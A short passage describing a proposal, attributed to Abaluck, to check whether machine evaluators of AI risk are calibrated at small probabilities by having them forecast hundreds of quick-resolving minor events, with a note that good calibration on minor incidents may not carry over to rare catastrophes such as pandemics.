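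Abaluck proposes having the same evaluators forecast many smaller things that resolve quickly, such as release dates, unreleased models' test scores, and security incidents short of a disaster. Machines have an advantage here because they can answer hundreds of questions a week. Suppose they give a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated minor incidents. About five should happen. If 15 do, their 1 percent estimates are too low, and the regulator should lower its threshold until someone corrects them. This would test whether the evaluators can estimate small probabilities, but they might still do well on stolen passwords and badly on pandemics, where they have almost nothing to learn from.
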